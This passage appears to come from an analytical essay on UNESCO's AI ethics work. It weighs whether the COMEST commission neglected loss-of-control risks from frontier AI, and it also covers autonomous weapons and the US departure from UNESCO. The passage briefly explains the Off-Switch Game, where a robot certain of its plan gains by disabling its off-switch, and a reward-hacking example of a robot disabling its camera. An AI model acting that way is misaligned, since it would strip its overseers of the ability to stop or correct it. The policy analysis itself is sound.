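Laws that changed because of an assessment are much harder to find. Chile is the best candidate. In May 2024, after completing its assessment, its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO announced that Chile had followed its recommendations. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's Act does, so UNESCO can claim only part of the credit. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the assessors found existing measures on data protection, cybersecurity and AI governance had already improved the country's standing in regional comparisons. The assessment cannot have caused those measures, because they were in place when it began, though it may lead to further changes.

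UNESCO itself is poorly placed to settle the matter. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), by the UN's independent Joint Inspection Unit, examined the agency's management as a whole. It found that UNESCO did not yet use evaluation results systematically in its planning and had no method for measuring what its advocacy and policy partnerships achieved. The number of countries taking part therefore measures activity and provides little evidence of whether people are better protected from harmful AI.

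### The United States and the leading companies

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its government did not vote for the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and attended the 2021 negotiations as an observer. UNESCO had 193 members at the time, so the Hariri Foundation is wrong to say that all 194 states adopted the text. The United States became the 194th member when it rejoined in July 2023. Two years later the State Department announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026.

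After that date the United States will have no duty to report to UNESCO on AI ethics. UNESCO reaches companies mainly through their governments, so it will lose its formal channel to the country where most of the leading developers are based. The practical loss may be small, because the federal government was already trying to remove AI rules and was unlikely to add new ones at UNESCO's request. According to the Hariri Foundation, the White House has set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

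UNESCO can still approach companies directly. In February 2024, eight companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce, agreed to apply the Recommendation in their work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. Governments outside the United States have more leverage than UNESCO because American companies want to sell to them. A ministry in Kenya or Chile can put UNESCO's questions to an American supplier whether or not the United States is a member, although a small customer may find it hard to insist on full answers. The EU can rely on law instead of purchasing power, because its AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market.

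## Did COMEST overlook the risks of the most capable AI?

Most of the American companies that UNESCO struggles to reach are developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such systems. COMEST wrote a good deal about weapons but very little about this risk.

Nobody seems to have criticised COMEST by name for overlooking the risks of the most capable AI. Van Norren's critique of the AI study is about whose values the principles express, and Bird and colleagues looked for gaps only in the EU and OECD frameworks. The charge is therefore an inference from COMEST's texts and from what others were writing at the time.

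### Hawking's fear

The working group knew of the fear that AI might wipe out humanity, which it attributed to the physicist Stephen Hawking in the first paragraph of the AI study. In paragraph 14 it said that no AI system was yet a general-purpose agent, able to take on many different kinds of task. But no chapter of the study is about losing control of AI, and none of the twelve principles mentions the possibility.

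Paragraph 14 accurately described the AI systems of February 2019. A program that could beat the best Go players could not also label photographs or translate a letter. This was a good reason not to treat an AI takeover as imminent, but a much weaker reason to say no more about it, because governments take years to reach agreement. Twelve days before the date on the study, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could summarise and translate a little without special training for either task. COMEST could hardly have rewritten its study in that time, but the distinction between narrow and general systems was already becoming less clear.

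The working group also told readers little about who else was worried. Computer scientists had already broken the problem into smaller parts that they could study in ordinary machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and could earn the reward by disabling its camera. People can want engineers to prevent this without believing in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. COMEST's list of twelve principles lacks a principle of safety, which could have covered such faults.

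COMEST did ask for human control "at all times". In 2017 it had been a little more specific, suggesting off-switches and ways of tracing what a robot did. These are sensible precautions for a factory robot, but a more capable machine might have a reason to keep people away from the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) explains why. In its model, a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or let a person decide. The plan is worth *u* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. A person who judges correctly will allow the plan when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative, so letting them decide is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than the robot could expect from either of its other options.

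A robot that is unsure about *u* therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, while one that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting and does better to disable the switch if it expects the person to make mistakes. COMEST did not need to reproduce this mathematics in its advice to governments, but it could have told them that keeping control of a capable machine was an unsolved research problem, which readers could not learn from its one-sentence principle.

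COMEST came closer to the technical problem in its robotics report. According to British Pugwash, the physicist John Finney deputised for Pugwash's president on the commission from 2012 to 2017. In an article on robotic warfare, Finney (2019) recalled COMEST's distinction between deterministic and cognitive robots, and warned that a cognitive robot's behaviour is essentially random outside the conditions in which it learned and could be catastrophic. But he was mainly interested in who would be responsible, and assigning responsibility does little to help after a large enough accident.

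### Autonomous weapons

COMEST was far more definite about weapons. By Finney's account, it concluded that deploying autonomous weapons would violate international humanitarian law, because the machines lack the technical ability to tell combatants from civilians or to keep force in proportion to a threat. It also argued that even with better technology, nobody could legitimately delegate the decision to kill to a machine, because only an accountable human may make it.

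Even so, COMEST recommended human control over weapons, not the complete ban that British Pugwash reported. An extract published by Alliance VITA may explain the difference. COMEST called the "do not harm" principle "a red line for robots", but only asked whether people who took the principle seriously should ban armed drones and autonomous weapons. For a weapon that chooses and attacks its targets alone, requiring human control is nearly the same as banning its use. The requirement does less than a ban to stop development, because a state could promise to keep humans in control and still build a weapon that can work without them.

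COMEST's position on armed drones was bolder in some ways, since people already controlled them. It advised states to reconsider using them, as they had done with anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. It feared continuous remote conflict in which attackers run no personal risk and their targets have no access to justice.

In the AI study, the working group returned to autonomous weapons and added cyberattacks and the risk of automated systems escalating a conflict very quickly (paragraphs 82 to 89). This is the best evidence that COMEST took catastrophic risk seriously, since a war that machines escalate faster than political leaders can react could kill enormous numbers of people without superintelligence. But a government chooses to build a weapon and give it authority to fire, whereas people who worry about frontier AI also worry about systems that act against their developers' wishes,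 perhaps in an office or a civilian laboratory, where rules about weapons offer no protection.

### Robots' moral status

COMEST was willing to speculate about other things. In a preliminary draft of the robotics report, its working group on emerging technologies wrote that nobody should rule out future robots having sentience and emotions and, as a result, moral status. *UNESCO science experts explore robots' rights*, a short notice from the Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética, a university chair in bioethics, quoted the sentence. The notice's headline went further than the draft, which had made the possibility depend on future advances in research. A being can also have moral status, meaning that it would be wrong to mistreat it, without having legal rights. The draft's sentence does not seem to have started a wider argument.

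In the passage that Alliance VITA quoted, COMEST's final report reserved dignity for people, partly on the grounds that robots are products of human creativity and still need technical support and maintenance. This is a poor argument, because a patient with a pacemaker needs technical support too. COMEST mentioned robots that learn better than a person only to warn against confusing robots with people. It could also have asked whether people would still be able to control such robots.

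### What the IEEE, the EU and the OECD did

The engineers at the IEEE initiative had taken up that question in a chapter on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which appeared in the first version of Ethically Aligned Design and stayed in the second. The second version came out in December 2017, so COMEST's working group could have read the chapter more than a year before it finished its study. Explore AI Ethics' *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), an outline of the second version, lists the chapter's main concerns. Unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems act with more autonomy across a wider range of tasks. Designers may find it much harder to make a system safe late in its development than at the beginning. Future systems might also change the world on a scale not seen since the Industrial Revolution.

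But the chapter is missing from the first edition of March 2019. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* cites "timing reasons" for the omission in its acknowledgements and says that the committee was still at work. The chapter on autonomous weapons was left out for the same reason. In the 2017 draft, that chapter had raised eleven issues, including arms races, untraceable attacks, use by domestic police forces, and weapons that fight one another before humans can intervene. COMEST's study therefore discussed autonomous weapons, while the IEEE's finished text, published a month later, had no chapter on them. The first edition does give some useful advice on control. It asks governments and industry to identify the decisions that they should never delegate to machines, which is more practical than asking for control at all times.

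The EU's expert group also became more tentative about long-term risks. In its December 2018 draft, it raised "longer-term concerns", including AI that improves itself without supervision. In the final guidelines, it noted that many people considered these concerns unrealistic.

In its 2019 principles, the OECD called for AI systems to be safe in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, but it did not specifically address general AI. When OECD governments revised the principles in May 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. COMEST had recommended off-switches for robots more than six years earlier. It deserves little credit for the OECD's change, but the change shows that COMEST's advice on robots was sound and that it should have carried more of that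 advice over into the AI study.

COMEST was fairly typical of official bodies in 2019, but researchers outside government had already shown that a short list of principles could cover the risks of the most capable AI. The Asilomar AI Principles, written at a January 2017 conference in California, called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks and for strict controls on AI designed to improve itself. Hawking endorsed them. The working group mentioned his fear in its first paragraph and could also have mentioned the precautions he supported.

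### Present harms and future ones

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, thought such fears were already getting too much attention. He explained why in *“Robot Ethics” Is Not an Oxymoron*, a Social Trends Institute interview about a talk he had given at UNESCO soon after COMEST released its robotics report. He complained that Elon Musk and transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, were creating "a climate of fear" and concentrating on science fiction. He wanted more discussion of problems that would affect daily life in communication, transport and health care. He did not mention superintelligence by name. He was also speaking more than a year before the AI study, so he was defending priorities that COMEST later followed, not the study itself.

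His examples make a good case for those priorities. They include phones that companies design to be addictive, workers who may lose their jobs, self-driving cars that cause accidents, and children and elderly people who depend on robots for care. He added that in some places, clean water, electricity and food may matter more than advanced technology. UNESCO could not ignore this point, because many of its member states had little AI of their own and more urgent uses for their money.

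But Coeckelbergh also complained that policy makers and philosophers often address a technology too late, when people are already using it. He wanted developers to think about ethics while they innovate. If this is right for care robots, it is at least as right for systems that people might be unable to correct later, and the IEEE's committee gave much the same reason for working on safety early. Coeckelbergh also thought that the moral status of robots, and whether it is wrong to kick them, deserved attention, but it is difficult to see why these questions are more pressing than whether people can keep control of robots.

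In newspapers and parliaments, attention to one kind of harm may well take attention away from the other. A minister who has been reading about killer robots might never ask whether the software that assesses benefit claims is fair. But a list of principles can cover both kinds of harm. COMEST could have added one sentence on safety, and it would have applied to a hospital system that fails with unfamiliar patients as well as to a future general-purpose agent. The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar point in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (January 2019), arguing that it was a mistake to divide the debate into near-term and long-term camps because the two sets of problems are connected.

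By the standards of 2019, COMEST reasonably gave most of its space to education, culture and the other subjects UNESCO knew best. Experts disagreed about whether general AI was decades away or would ever arrive, and an ethics commission could not settle the question. But COMEST's failure to include even a short passage on what governments should watch for is harder to excuse, because they would have had some use for one by now. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

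Coeckelbergh may still be right about present harms. People now use the same general-purpose models for homework, medical questions and job applications, so a government that wants to deal with bias or dependence has to understand frontier AI anyway.

### UNESCO and frontier AI since the study

The 2021 Recommendation filled part of the gap. It added a principle of safety and security and said that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It also told states not to give AI systems legal personality, which settled the question of robots' rights more firmly than COMEST had. Its discussion of the long term focused on how AI could challenge people's special sense of experience and agency, which is about how humans understand themselves rather than about losing control of AI.

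In the preamble to their 2020 draft, UNESCO's experts wrote that addressing risks "should not hamper innovation" but should encourage responsible research. This is reasonable for most uses of AI, such as a tutoring program that a school can test on a few classes and correct. But it gives governments little help with a system so risky that its developers ought to delay it, because any delay hampers innovation.

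UNESCO faced an argument of this kind in March 2023, when more than a thousand people, many of them in the technology industry, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. It responded by urging governments to implement the Recommendation without delay. Later that year it published a paper that used the Recommendation to examine foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. UNESCO evidently thought that the existing text was adequate for the new systems and that governments were applying it too slowly. This is a fair answer on discrimination or privacy but less convincing on loss of control, for which the Recommendation offers general demands for oversight and few details.

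COMEST does not appear to have published a report on frontier AI since 2025, or revised its twelve principles. Other bodies have taken on much of the work. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities and risks of AI. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, the one area of extreme risk on which COMEST had detailed advice.
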